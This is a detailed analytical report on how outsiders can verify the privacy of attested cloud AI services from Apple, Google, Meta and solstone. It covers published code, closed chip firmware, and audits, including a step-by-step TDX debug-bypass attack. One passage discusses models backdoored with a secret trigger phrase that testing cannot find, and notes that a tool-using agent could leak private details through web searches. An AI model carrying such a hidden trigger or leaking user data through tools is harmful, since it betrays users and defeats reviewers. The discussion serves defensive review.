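The service reached users before most of the research material did. Apple was already using Google's servers for some new features by early July, according to *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026). The preview was due to grow over the summer. Apple said in June that the servers would gain the full set of protections only gradually, but it did not list which ones were missing at the start.

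There is little sign that Apple has since released the promised research material. On 18 August, its security blog had nothing newer than the June announcement. The Security Guide's contents page had no chapter named for Google Cloud when ConductAtlas captured it on 14 August, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the page by 21 October. An existing chapter with another title could still cover the new servers. Apple could also have released the tools or binaries without a blog post, or in the weeks since October. As of early December, the promises seem not yet fulfilled, though Apple said it would update the guide this year and has a few weeks left to do so.

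The binaries may already be late. If Apple had logged a release on 8 June, the day of the announcement, the 90-day rule would have required it to publish the image by 6 September. Apple said its core requirements were unchanged, but it gave no deadline for the Google version and may not apply the rule to a preview.

The host stack's status is also unclear. On 23 June, Lugani and Narjala (2026) repeated in *Verifiable, private AI* that it was open source. They also announced a separate set of open-source tools for encrypting prompts and directed readers to the tools' GitHub repository, but gave no repository for the host stack. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla did not give one either.

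### Google's Private AI Compute

Google also runs its own attested service, Private AI Compute, which it introduced in November 2025 to process requests from Pixel phones with Gemini models. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company publishes a cryptographic hash of each application binary in a public ledger before the binary handles any traffic, and third-party auditors can examine the binaries and the source code. Pixel owners can check their phone's network logs to see when it used the service.

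The public therefore gets a list of releases but not the releases themselves. An outsider could see that Google had changed its software twice in a week, for example, but not what had changed. To learn more, the public depends on the auditors and on what Google allows them to publish. This arrangement resembles level 2 of the framework by Kocaoğullar and her co-authors, though Google's paper doesn't mention reproducible builds.

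Outsiders also see less of the attestation process than they do with PCC. A phone checks only the first server it contacts, which then checks the next one, and so on until the request reaches the server running the model. The servers behind the first one must match reference values that Google keeps internally. Those that pass receive a secret key, and phones communicate only with servers that can show they control it. For the later servers, the phone relies on Google's own checks, which outsiders couldn't inspect when the service launched.

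Google is more open about the part of the system that collects usage statistics. Open-source software inside protected hardware processes the individual records and releases only anonymous totals. Google says outsiders can verify this. It has also made the binaries of Android and some other products available for inspection.

For later releases of Private AI Compute, Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and confirm that it includes only approved binaries, citing the risk of undetectable modifications. It also planned to open more of the code and binaries to inspection and to pay people who find flaws in the service. The 2025 paper gives no dates for these plans.

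The 2025 design discarded a user's data at the end of each session. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduced persistent memory that works across a user's devices. An auditor who had confirmed the deletion in 2025 would now have to check what data the system keeps, who can unlock it, and whether the system deletes it when the user asks.

### The gaps solstone has published

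The company sol pbc makes solstone, a journaling program whose AI model can run on the user's own computer. Users whose computers are too old for this can pay to run the same model in the cloud, on protected hardware in Microsoft's data centres. In *confidential processing* (2026), jer and extro of sol pbc summarise the security white paper the company published for this service in November.

Before solstone sends anything, it checks signed evidence about the server's processor, its graphics processor and the software the server loaded at startup. The values it expects are part of the open-source program the user installed. The company can't make solstone accept different server software without issuing a new version of the program.

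Anyone can read the recipe for building the server's disk image, which identifies every input by its hash. The company also publishes a boot file from which outsiders can recalculate the measurements that the image determines. The white paper saves reviewers a lot of searching because, for each claim that the design depends on, it cites a specific line of code or a published record, or states that the claim rests only on the company's own tests.

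The company rates its own reproducible build as only partial, however, and no outsider has rebuilt the image. It also published a list of problems. It plans to fix these in the next server image and the version of solstone that goes with it:

- The model server keeps a store of recent prompts for each journal, to speed up repeated work. Nothing clears it until newer prompts push the old ones out or the machine restarts.
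- A second store, for pictures, doesn't keep different users' journals separate.
- solstone accepts three families of processor, although the service uses only one.
- The image doesn't explicitly turn on a protection called kernel lockdown.
- The minimum firmware version may be older than the newest one from AMD, which makes the processors.

These other gaps have no date for a fix:

- There is no public log outside the company's control, and the company holds all the keys that sign its public records.
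- The evidence doesn't show that a machine belongs to the company, or where it is.
- No relay hides the user's network address, and the company's portal sees the user's credential on each connection.
- solstone doesn't check AMD's list of revoked certificates.
- The size and timing of streamed answers are visible on the network.
- Someone who records traffic today might be able to read it later with a powerful quantum computer.

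The two stores of prompts and pictures are probably the most important for an ordinary user, because they can keep private material in the server's memory after the user gets an answer. An attestation would not have revealed either store. The company read the model server's source code and found that the picture store was shared. Published code is supposed to make this kind of reading possible.

The company argues that it can't change what solstone accepts without visibly sending everyone a new release. The missing log weakens that argument, because one person might receive a special version without other users knowing.

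The post also describes known flaws that stayed in service. The company had just introduced a server image that repaired a security flaw in the kernel and another in the model server's code for loading media. It left the old image running while users updated solstone, and even users with the latest version could still be connected to that image.

Operators rarely list so many of their own faults, and a reviewer can use the list to decide where to start. But it includes only the faults the company knows about, and nobody independent has checked it. The company intends to fix these faults before it arranges an outside rebuild and a security audit. That may be a sensible use of a limited budget, since auditors wouldn't use their time rediscovering known problems, but until those checks are done, users have to rely on the company's account.

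### Meta, Microsoft and two smaller services

The same post compares solstone with Apple's and Meta's services and with two smaller ones, Tinfoil and Privatemode. The comparison comes from a competitor and is based on what each company has published. The company says "not found" in its table means that it didn't find a feature, which may still exist. By its own count, solstone is ahead on two points, level on five and behind on the rest.

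The five services differ partly in how firmly they tie the encrypted connection to the attested machine. In all five, the hardware's evidence identifies a key that the connection uses. Apple, Tinfoil and Privatemode rely on that key alone. Meta's service also produces a fresh report for each connection, with a random value from the start of the exchange, and solstone's server signs a second statement based on the live connection. These extra proofs can make it harder to redirect a user to the wrong machine, but they don't make more code available to reviewers.

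Meta has relied partly on an outside ledger and commissioned auditors, the same approach as Google. Microsoft's Signing Transparency log doesn't cover any service that runs AI models for users.

### Reasons for keeping code private

Operators explain what they release in more detail than what they withhold. Apple said in 2024 that cloud AI providers often treat their software as proprietary, but it was describing other companies' services. It describes the published source code for its own service, Private Cloud Compute, as the components that implement security mechanisms and apply privacy policies. One practical argument for a partial release, suggested by this description, is that reviewers can concentrate on the code that is supposed to protect users.

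The argument is reasonable for the log filter, because if every log has to pass through one program, reading that program carefully may be more useful than reading a hundred others that write to it. But private data also passes through code that nobody classifies as a security component, like the gateway that recorded whole conversations by mistake. Apple's full binaries partly make up for the missing source, since a determined reviewer can still examine those programs.

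Google describes the first audit as a foundation and the published hashes as a first step, but doesn't explain why it didn't release the binaries to the public at launch. Commercial secrecy is a plausible reason, since the software that serves Gemini efficiently would interest competitors. Apple's licence is consistent with the same concern, since it lets people check the code but not build a product from it. Companies may also worry about helping attackers, although this is a less persuasive reason for Apple, which already gives attackers and researchers the same binaries.

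The table compares the release terms of Apple's two versions of PCC, Google's service and solstone.

| | PCC on Apple's servers | PCC on Google Cloud | Google Private AI Compute | solstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Selected security components | Open-source host stack announced, no repository given | Third-party auditors only, for the main service | Public build recipe and open-source client |
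| **Binaries** | Every production build | All promised | Hashes public, binaries for auditors | Boot file public |
| **Rebuildable by outsiders** | No | Not stated | Not stated | Partly, and no outsider has done it yet |
| **Licence** | Limited use, for security research and verification | Open source for the host stack, otherwise not stated | No public licence stated for the main service | Open source for the client |
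| **Test environment** | VRE on a Mac | Research tools and live servers promised | Inspection of attestation evidence planned | None described, but outsiders can recalculate measurements |
| **Publication delay promised** | 90 days at most, or sooner with relevant updates | No deadline given | Hashes before use, no date for wider access | No deadline given |

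## Components that outsiders cannot review

An operator can publish only the code it controls. An attested AI server also runs code from chip makers and loads model weights, the billions of numbers a model learns during training. Chip makers publish some of their code in full but withhold other parts even from the cloud companies that buy their chips.

### From the processor to the model

For some components, outsiders can get the source code and rebuild the exact binary. For others, they can read source code but can't confirm that the binary in use was built from it, or they get only a binary or nothing they can study.

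Microcode, the code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions, is among the least open components. When Intel published the source for TDX, its trusted execution environment, it left out low-level code such as microcode, according to Google (2023). One missing piece is MCHECK, which runs as part of a microcode update and checks, among other things, that the machine has correctly set up the memory reserved for TDX. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) describe MCHECK as undocumented, closed source and complex. Although they were reviewing TDX for Google with Intel's help, they did not get MCHECK's source.

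Intel is much more open about the TDX module, the program that protects confidential virtual machines on its processors. Its public repository, *tdx-module*, contains the source code and build instructions, so users can reproduce the official binary. Intel offers the same for the loader that starts the module. Open code also allows reviews that would otherwise be very hard. Researchers from LMU Munich, Intel and National Taiwan University checked the module with formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that a program behaves as specified. They published their tools and results in *Reproduction Package for TACAS 2026 Article 'A Case Study in Firmware Verification'* (2026), so others can repeat the work. But there is a lot to review, since version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to the module by Swidowski and colleagues' count. Google Cloud's release notes also list new flaws in TDX firmware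 in February and August 2026.

SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX, relies on a small security processor with its own firmware. AMD (2023) announced that it was sharing technical details of SEV-SNP and pointed to a public code repository. As of May 2024, AMD's repository held the source for one firmware version, which was for its fourth-generation server processors. ScanCode LicenseDB's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) Firmware License* classifies the terms as free but restricted. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* adds that the code lacks basic documentation. By August 2026, Google Cloud was offering AI machines with AMD's fifth-generation processors, so a reviewer of that source may be studying an older product than the one in use.

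The AMD source code also covers only part of what an attestation depends on. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes four layers on the third-generation chips, Milan: startup code fixed in the chip, a bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode. Shen and Qin call the security processor a proprietary black box.

NVIDIA has released the source of its kernel driver, which connects the operating system to the GPU, but most of the code for confidential computing remains closed. Some of that closed code comes as binaries with the driver, and the rest stays inside the GPU.

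Google's Titan chip checks a server's startup code before the server can join Google's production systems. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) lists OpenTitan, an open-source chip project, among the projects Google uses for Titan. Outsiders can study this related design, but they can't confirm what is in the chips in Google's data centres. Google's TPUs, the chips that run the models in Private AI Compute, are proprietary. Google considers their protection comparable to that of a typical TEE.

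Outsiders' access to the inference code, which feeds prompts to a model and collects its answers, varies more by service. Apple doesn't name this code among the PCC projects with published source, though researchers can get the binaries. An operator that uses an open-source model server, as the OpenPcc prototype did with vLLM, can let anyone read most of the inference code.

| Component | What outsiders can get | Status |
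|---|---|---|
| Intel microcode, including MCHECK | Source unavailable | Closed even to Google's reviewers |
| Intel TDX module and loader | Public source, rebuildable | Build instructions published |
| AMD SEV firmware | Source, readable only | One fourth-generation version, as of May 2024 |
| AMD startup code | Binary only at best | Outsiders have reverse-engineered parts of it |
| NVIDIA kernel driver | Source, readable at least | Researchers can modify and run it |
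| NVIDIA GPU firmware and CUDA | Binary only, or unavailable | Few public specifications |
| Google Titan and TPU firmware | Unavailable | Titan draws on an open-source project |
| Host software for PCC on Google Cloud | Unclear | Announced as open source, no repository given |
| PCC inference code on Apple's servers | Binary only | Published with each production build |
| Private AI Compute inference code | Unavailable to the public | Google offers code and binaries to auditors |
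| Model weights | Depends on the operator | A hash can identify them |

### Studying NVIDIA's GPUs from outside

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tried to work out how confidential computing operates on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. They added recording code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers to see when the drivers contacted each part of the GPU. They couldn't do this with CUDA, the closed software that programs use to run calculations on the GPU, so they loaded modified libraries alongside it and watched some of its activity indirectly. They then compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

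Some basic facts remained uncertain, including which of the GPU's security processors performs attestation. A 2023 talk at NVIDIA's conference described one processor doing it, while the company's patents described another. The researchers note that both are inside the protected boundary, so the difference doesn't affect security. But someone looking for bugs in the attestation code would need to know which processor runs it.

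The researchers also tested a firewall that should stop the host, the machine's main system outside the protected environment, from reading the GPU's control registers. Their program read all 4,194,304 positions in the relevant address range. With confidential computing turned off, about 333,000 positions (7.94%) returned a nonzero value. With it turned on, only 1,042 did. NVIDIA has not documented what the exposed registers do, so the researchers could not say whether any of them were dangerous. NVIDIA could settle much of this by publishing a description of each one.

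Data takes six types of path between the processor and the GPU, and the researchers could study five through the open drivers. On the path for control commands, for example, they found that the system encrypts the commands but leaves some of the surrounding information readable. A hostile host could use this to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat or reorder commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting this information too.

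The remaining path, used by CUDA, carries users' data and the model's weights, so it is probably the most important of the six for protecting a user's prompt. The researchers saw CUDA collect two sets of encryption keys, but they could not see how it used them because that code is closed. They could only describe how the protection should work, and they marked its actual security as unknown.

The GPU's attestation report contains 64 records of firmware and settings, which the customer's software compares with reference values signed by NVIDIA. A match means only that NVIDIA has approved the firmware.

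Work like this also goes out of date. The researchers tested a single H100, while PCC on Google Cloud runs on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. Judging from the drivers, NVIDIA appears to have moved some startup tasks to a different security processor on Blackwell. Some Blackwell systems let customers share the fast network that connects the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on one of them, the B300, the host still controls this network. A customer can check each GPU's state and the network health visible from inside the virtual machine. PCC may not use this arrangement, but a reviewer would have to establish that separately.

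### What reviewers can learn from model weights

An operator can include a hash of the model's weights in the measurement. A user's device can then confirm that the server has loaded the listed model, which makes it hard to secretly give one person a different model. Reading the weights is much less useful than reading code. A reviewer can find the line of code that logs prompts, but no single part of a weights file shows how the model will respond to a certain request. Certifying only the architecture, as suggested in the framework for models that change often, would reveal even less, because two models with the same architecture can respond completely differently.

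Reviewers therefore have to run a model to learn how it behaves, and they can try only a small share of the possible prompts. Suppose that someone has trained a model to misbehave when it sees a secret five-word phrase, with each word taken from a list of 10,000. The number of possible phrases is

10,000⁵ = 10²⁰

A reviewer who tried a billion different random phrases would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of including a model's hidden trigger phrase. With the model's weights, the reviewer could run tests without an operator's daily limits and study the model's internal calculations. This might reveal a suspicious pattern, but it couldn't rule out every hidden trigger.

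Weights are usually less of a threat to privacy than code, because they can't open a network connection or write to a disk themselves. The surrounding software controls where the model's output goes. If it goes only to the person who sent the prompt, a badly behaved model could mislead that person but couldn't send the prompt to anyone else. An agent with access to tools is riskier. While answering a question about an email, it could put a private detail into a web search. PCC on Google Cloud is meant for this kind of work. Reviewers of such a service should examine which tools the model can use and what information can leave through them.

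Anyone can study the weights of at least one operator's model, because solstone's cloud service runs the same model that its users can run on their own computers. Apple's test environment comes with a demonstration model, not the production one. In its 2025 paper, Google offers auditors binaries and source code but doesn't mention weights. Either company could have given an auditor production weights under a private agreement.

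### Whether one closed component defeats the privacy claim

If nobody outside NVIDIA can review the GPU's firmware, publishing the rest of the code may seem pointless, because one component that doesn't behave as claimed could break the privacy promise.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* calls a component sensitive if an attacker who controlled it could expose or alter users' data. Other components can stay closed as long as outsiders can review the boundary that keeps them away from the data. For example, a network card handles a request only after the user's device has encrypted it. Secret firmware on the card could delay or drop the request but couldn't read it, so reviewers can concentrate on the encryption instead of the card.

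The objection does apply to GPU firmware. A GPU has to process prompts in readable form, and its security processors hold the keys that protect data entering and leaving the GPU. The objection applies similarly to microcode, because the processor's protections depend on it.

A closed component can also keep reviewers from excluding other parts of the system. The connection between the processor and the GPU should carry private data only in encrypted form, so that reviewers can ignore any equipment along it. But closed CUDA software appears to manage much of that protection. Under the framework's rule, reviewers can't ignore the connection until someone has examined that software.

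Even good encryption can leave patterns visible. Gu and colleagues found that some large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, a difference that could reveal a transfer's size to a hostile host. Partly to guard against such side channels, Apple treats the host software on Google Cloud as part of PCC's trusted computing base, although confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust the host.

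If a component inside the boundary is closed, outsiders can no longer verify that nobody can read the data. They may still be able to verify most of a narrower claim, that nobody can read it unless the component's maker has been careless or dishonest. NCC Group, which Google hired to assess Private AI Compute in 2025, considered this reliance on the maker unavoidable. Whoever designs and builds the hardware that runs the model could extract data through a hidden channel in the chip. In theory, a service could avoid this by computing on encrypted data, or by splitting each request among several companies so that none of them sees all of it. NCC Group judged both methods far too slow for modern AI.

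NVIDIA says its technology means "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. This could be true of companies that build a service with NVIDIA's chips, but if NCC Group is right, it can't be guaranteed for NVIDIA itself.

The narrower claim gives more reassurance when the component's maker doesn't run the service. NVIDIA makes the GPUs for PCC on Google Cloud, but Google runs the data centres. If the firmware secretly copied prompts, NVIDIA would still need a way to get them out, perhaps through a flaw in the host software. In Private AI Compute, Google both makes the TPUs and runs the servers. The protections can still stop a rogue employee, but they give less reassurance to someone who distrusts Google as a company. Apple's own servers have the same limitation, since Apple designs their chips.

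### Substitutes for source code

Researchers can sometimes analyse a binary when they can't get the source code. Apple makes this easier by publishing unencrypted copies of sepOS and iBoot. Shen and Qin had less material when they studied how Milan processors protect the secret behind their attestations.

AMD designed these processors so that old firmware, which may have known flaws, could not pass itself off as new. The chip starts with a root secret, s₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly to get a secret for each firmware version v:

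sᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(s₂₅₅)

Here H is a hash function, and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies it. Version 11's secret is therefore the root secret after 244 hashes, and one more hash gives version 10's. Calculating version 11's secret from version 10's would mean reversing the hash, which is not feasible. The scheme works only if nobody gets the root secret, because anyone who has it can calculate the secrets for all versions.

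Shen and Qin extracted the root secret using software alone. Someone who controls a server and does the same could forge an attestation for any firmware version, including one that fixes the flaw they exploited. The researchers began with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details, so they had to reverse-engineer the firmware to understand it. They reported their first attack to AMD in January 2026, more than four years after the disclosure. Their result applies to Milan, and they did not test an AI service.

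This shows that outsiders can find serious flaws in closed firmware, but that it can take skilled people years. Shen and Qin could at least work on an ordinary AMD processor and motherboard. The TPU platform, which Google builds for its own service, would be harder to study this way. Closed firmware does get some private review. AMD (2026) lists flaws that its own staff and third parties found in audits, including one that could let a privileged attacker turn on a debugging interface inside the chip. The public gets a short description of each flaw and a fix, but can't see how much code the auditors covered.

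Apple requires independent roots of trust for sensitive components of PCC on Google Cloud. This is a good defence against the kind of forgery Shen and Qin demonstrated, because an attacker with one vendor's secret would still lack the other's. If each root had a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.04%. The chance would be higher if the two shared a weakness, such as a bug in the software that checks both signatures. Two roots of trust also can't reveal a flaw in the firmware they identify.

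Someone who extracts the secret from a chip they bought could use it to impersonate a genuine server. Apple's ledger of Google machines helps prevent this if the software that checks attestations also consults the ledger and rejects machines that aren't listed. A permanent record would also make it harder to add a special machine for spying on a few users and later deny that it existed. But the ledger doesn't show what is inside the machines' chips, so the approved hardware would include any dishonest change made before a machine joined the fleet.

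Apple takes high-resolution images of its servers and carries out audits in the data centre with a third party watching. These checks can reveal an extra chip or a replaced part, but they are much less likely to reveal a small change to the circuits inside a chip.

The framework mentions inspecting random samples of hardware as another option. If someone has tampered with 1% of the boards in a fleet of 10,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including an altered one. If the attacker has changed only one board, the chance falls to 3%. Imaging every server avoids this problem if the images are good enough to show the change. The public still has to trust the people who were allowed to look, as it does with the report Apple commissioned on how it prepares PCC servers.

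## Audits commissioned by the operators

An operator can commission an outside firm to audit code and machines that it keeps from the public. The operator chooses the firm, pays it and decides what it may see. Google and Meta each paid for such audits of their AI services in 2025. Apple pays accountants for a different kind of audit, which checks how it prepares PCC's servers. Google and Microsoft have also had their own researchers examine TDX, Intel's trusted execution environment, with Intel's help.

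### Three audits of AI services

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review Private AI Compute. Meta hired two firms to review Private Processing, the service behind WhatsApp's message summaries. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents Trail of Bits' findings, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) presents NCC Group's.

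| | NCC Group for Google | Trail of Bits for Meta | NCC Group for Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid by** | Google | Meta | Meta |
| **Reviewers** | Ten consultants | Six consultants | Eight named consultants |
| **Access** | Documents, selected source code, some internal tools over a shared screen | All source code, documents, working servers | Source code, documents, development servers |
| **Effort** | 100 person-days from spring 2025, 15 of them on the public summary | 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025, then 5 days checking fixes | 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 |
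| **Version** | One dated version of the encryption library, no production release named | The unfinished system as it stood in February | Code copied at the start of the review |
| **Findings** | 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational | 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational |
| **Fixes** | None marked as fixed | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
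| **Public** | Summary only | Full report | Full report |

### Flaws that a valid attestation would have hidden

Several of the most serious flaws in WhatsApp's service involved data that the measurement left out. Each server read a settings file after the hardware had measured its software. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a malicious Meta employee could have added a setting that made the server load an extra program at startup, and that program could have copied every message to a secret server. The attestation would still have matched the published software, because the measurement didn't cover the settings file. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings and restricts the characters they can contain.

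A similar flaw affected the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The host, which the design treats as a possible attacker, could have supplied a table listing an invented device with permission to read protected memory. Meta fixed this by adding the expected table's hash to the measurement.

The phone's checks had gaps too. They relied on the version number that a server's AMD firmware reported about itself, so old firmware with known flaws could pass as new. They also accepted old attestations, so someone who broke into one server once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them to run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Meta now puts a random value from each connection into the attestation.

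Meta fixed these four flaws before launch, but it only partly resolved two of the eight high-severity findings. Outsiders still can't rebuild the server images from source, and Meta can't fully prove the origin and integrity of the processors that sign its attestations. It now publishes a hash of each processor's certificate, which later auditors can check.

The eight unresolved findings have low or informational ratings. One is the possible logging of sensitive data on the user's phone. Meta replied that it relies on code review and on collecting little data. The report is inconsistent about another finding, a weakness in how the service computes hashes for files that stay private. The executive summary counts it as resolved, but the detailed list marks it as unresolved and includes Meta's reasons for not fixing it.

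### Where Meta's two auditors disagreed

Both firms noticed that phones trusted the firmware's own version number. Hess and colleagues rated this high, and Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it low. Both teams also seem to have found the unmeasured settings file. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that someone could change network addresses and ports in it without detection, and again rated the problem low. Hess and colleagues realised that the file could make the server run new code.

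Phones accepted the log's signed proof for a server image no matter how old the image was, so an attacker could have kept using a version with known flaws. This time Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the problem as more serious, considering it one of their three most notable findings, while Hess and colleagues called it informational. When NCC Group retested on 10 April, it found that proofs now expired after 90 days. Trail of Bits later recorded a limit of three weeks for server images.

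The two teams described the transparency log differently. Hess and colleagues wrote that Meta must register approved code in a public ledger that only allows additions. Bakos Lang and colleagues found no such ledger in the code they reviewed, only files that Cloudflare had signed and published, without the tree of hashes that would expose a deletion. They told Meta that its terminology was slightly misleading. Meta may have changed the system between the reviews. However, Hess and colleagues also noted that the log depends on one company being honest, and Meta left that finding unresolved. Users therefore still have to trust Cloudflare not to sign or remove entries improperly.

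heise online's *Writing Help* adds the two lists together and gets 49 vulnerabilities, but this counts shared findings twice. About seven seem to appear on both lists, which leaves 42 different ones. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws both firms missed. NCC Group found 7 of the 28 flaws on Trail of Bits' list, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all the flaws in the system, its own 21 findings suggest a total of

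28 × 21 / 7 = 84

so about half would have remained undiscovered. This estimate is very uncertain. With five shared findings the total would be 118, and with nine it would be 65. The firms didn't examine exactly the same things, which makes the estimate too high, but flaws that are easy for one firm to find are often easy for the other, which makes it too low. Many of the findings are also minor. Still, two competent teams reviewing the same service in the same months produced mostly different lists, so a single audit probably misses a lot.

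### What NCC Group could confirm at Google

NCC Group reviewed selected parts of Google's service. The contract excluded the phone apps that use the service and the AMD-based platform that protects the intermediate servers. The consultants read all the code of the front-end server, which receives requests from phones, and generally thought well of it.

The auditors had less direct access to other parts of the system. To find out whether a crash could expose a user's data, they watched by screen share as Google's staff crashed three running programs. No copy of the programs' memory appeared, but Google's crash tool showed error messages, which could contain private text if a programmer had logged it by mistake.

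Google replied that its software removes everything except fixed text from log messages wherever it handles user data. It acknowledged that this filter could have bugs and said automated tests check for them. The consultants had to rely on Google's assurance that private data never reaches the error messages. They recommended that third-party auditors evaluate the logging rules. Logging is one of the likeliest ways for an honest operator to leak data, and it therefore still needed a proper review.

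The consultants also reviewed a list of more than 370 internal services that the system could contact, but they could check each one only lightly, and some of the links to the services' code definitions were broken. The instructions for checking the transparency log didn't explain how to confirm that the signing keys belonged to Google, so an auditor who followed them could have accepted a release signed with an attacker's key. NCC Group noted that only Google and the auditors it admits can check whether anyone has compromised the service's components.

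None of the 11 findings would allow an easy, large-scale leak. One of the three medium-risk findings was that someone inside Google might identify a user by comparing when different servers handled a request. Google answered that this is hard in practice because many people use the service at once. The other two could let an attacker overload a program by exhausting its memory, and Google said it was working on them.

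NCC Group concluded that users get strong protection from rogue employees but not from a decision by Google as a whole. Google could, for example, make its central authorisation system approve a modified server that copies requests elsewhere. In its technical paper, Google describes the result more simply, writing that an external auditor "validated that our system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines". This is a reasonable description of a design review, but a reader might think the auditor had confirmed that the running service follows the design. NCC Group recommended further testing of the live system to establish that.

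NCC Group gave Google the detailed findings in private reports. Google's published audits contain mostly titles, ratings and short explanations, whereas Meta's let readers follow a flaw from the faulty code to the repair.

### Three reviews of Intel's TDX module

PCC relies on Intel's TDX module in Google's data centres. Google and Microsoft, both Intel customers, have reviewed the module in depth. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a review done for Google before the module's release. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) covers version 1.5, which Swidowski and colleagues reviewed again for Google in 2025.

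Researchers from Google and Microsoft, both Intel customers, worked alongside Intel's own researchers on these reviews. Intel didn't hire a consultancy, so they weren't commissioned audits in the usual sense. Google and Microsoft had good reasons to look for flaws because they sell cloud services that depend on the module, but they also had some interest in reassuring their own customers.

| | Google, 2023 | Microsoft, 2024 | Google, 2025 |
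|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Source code and design documents, no test machine | Source code and design documents, plus an emulator the team built | Source code, documents and a working machine |
| **Time** | Nine months | Four months | Five months |
| **Version** | 1.0, before release | 1.5 | 1.5, the latest production release |
| **Findings** | 10 confirmed issues | 2 high, 4 medium | 1 high, 4 with scores of 4.1 to 4.4 out of 10 |
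| **Fixes** | Before the processors' production release | All six | All five, according to Intel |
| **Public** | Report with details of some issues | Technical summary | Technical report with demonstration attacks |

None of the reviews covered the source code of MCHECK, Intel's closed startup check. Google's first team considered the most serious flaw to be an interrupt-handling mistake that let untrusted code run with the highest privileges. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*, Intel fixed nine of the ten issues by changing TDX's code.

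Microsoft's team found a way to forge attestations. Using only one computer, a dishonest cloud company could have started to move a virtual machine it controlled, then rewritten the machine's identity to match a customer's. The TDX module would have signed an attestation for the altered machine, and the customer would have sent it secrets.

The flaw that Google's team found in 2025 also involved moving a running virtual machine between computers, a feature known as live migration. Each virtual machine has a debug setting that lets the host read its memory. The module refuses to turn this on for a machine that can migrate. The researchers got around the refusal as follows:

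1. The host on the receiving computer starts importing the machine's settings, with debugging turned off, then interrupts the import.
2. It calls another function, which sets up new machines, and asks for debugging to be turned on. In the same request it includes a different setting that is invalid.
3. The function saves the debug setting, reaches the invalid one and reports an error. It doesn't undo the change it has already made.
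4. The host resumes the import, which doesn't check the debug setting again.

The host can then obtain the key that decrypts the virtual machine's memory. The customer would have checked an attestation before the move and found nothing wrong. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a real machine. Intel fixed the flaw by blocking the setup function once an import has begun.

The attack worked only on virtual machines that allow migration. Intel sent customers the fix between September and December 2025, several months before PCC started running in Google's data centres, so the attack probably never threatened PCC users.

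Microsoft's researchers had reviewed live migration the year before and found four vulnerabilities. They may have missed this one, or it may have entered the code later. Either way, their careful review didn't ensure that the feature was safe a year later. Swidowski and colleagues conclude that confidential computing needs repeated improvement and other defences around it.

### Apple's quarterly SOC 3 reports

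Apple hires the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) for a different kind of examination, which results in a SOC 3 report. The report gives the auditor's opinion on whether a company's controls (its procedures and safeguards) worked as management says they did. Apple publishes one each quarter, covering the previous 12 months. In July 2026 it listed four reports. The newest covered May 2025 to April 2026, a period that ended before Apple announced PCC on Google Cloud.

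The reports cover PCC's provisioning system, which prepares servers for use. Before a server can receive users' requests, it needs a certificate from Apple. Staff from three separate teams must take part in issuing these certificates, sometimes for thousands of servers at once. Each server must pass five checks, including software checks that it is genuine Apple hardware, that nobody has tampered with it, and that its measurement is in the transparency log. EY tested the controls and concluded that they were effective throughout the year.

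EY examined the preparation of servers. It did not test the code that deletes user data, though Apple's statement in the same document promises to keep decrypted user data only as long as a request requires. EY also did not examine the physical security that three outside companies provide at some of the data centres, and it gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services or on Apple's wider cybersecurity programme.

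A controls audit and a code review can reach opposite conclusions about the same service. Suppose a PCC release contained a bug that wrote prompts to a readable log. Apple could still install that release on genuine servers, confirm that its measurement was in the transparency log, and have the right people approve each certificate. EY could then correctly report that the controls had worked, and only someone who read or tested the software would find the bug.

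A code review might find no flaws even though a careless employee has approved a tampered-with server. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta document who has handled each processor, since better server code can't make up for missing records. A controls audit suits this problem because it tracks a procedure over a whole year, whereas a code review usually examines the software at one moment.

The SOC 3 reports are of limited use to the public. They contain an opinion and a description of the system, but no list of individual tests and results. EY intends them for Apple's management, business customers and members of Apple's programme that lends special iPhones to researchers. Others may read them only if they agree not to rely on them and not to mention EY in any public document.

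### What operators' money and access can buy

Paid auditors can examine things that outsiders can't. Bakos Lang and colleagues evaluated the instructions Meta gives its models and the private model that checks summaries, both of which Meta releases only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. Hess and colleagues started WhatsApp's server images under host software they had modified to behave maliciously, as a dishonest employee might do. Gu's team at IBM, by contrast, had to mark part of NVIDIA's protection as unknown because the code was closed.

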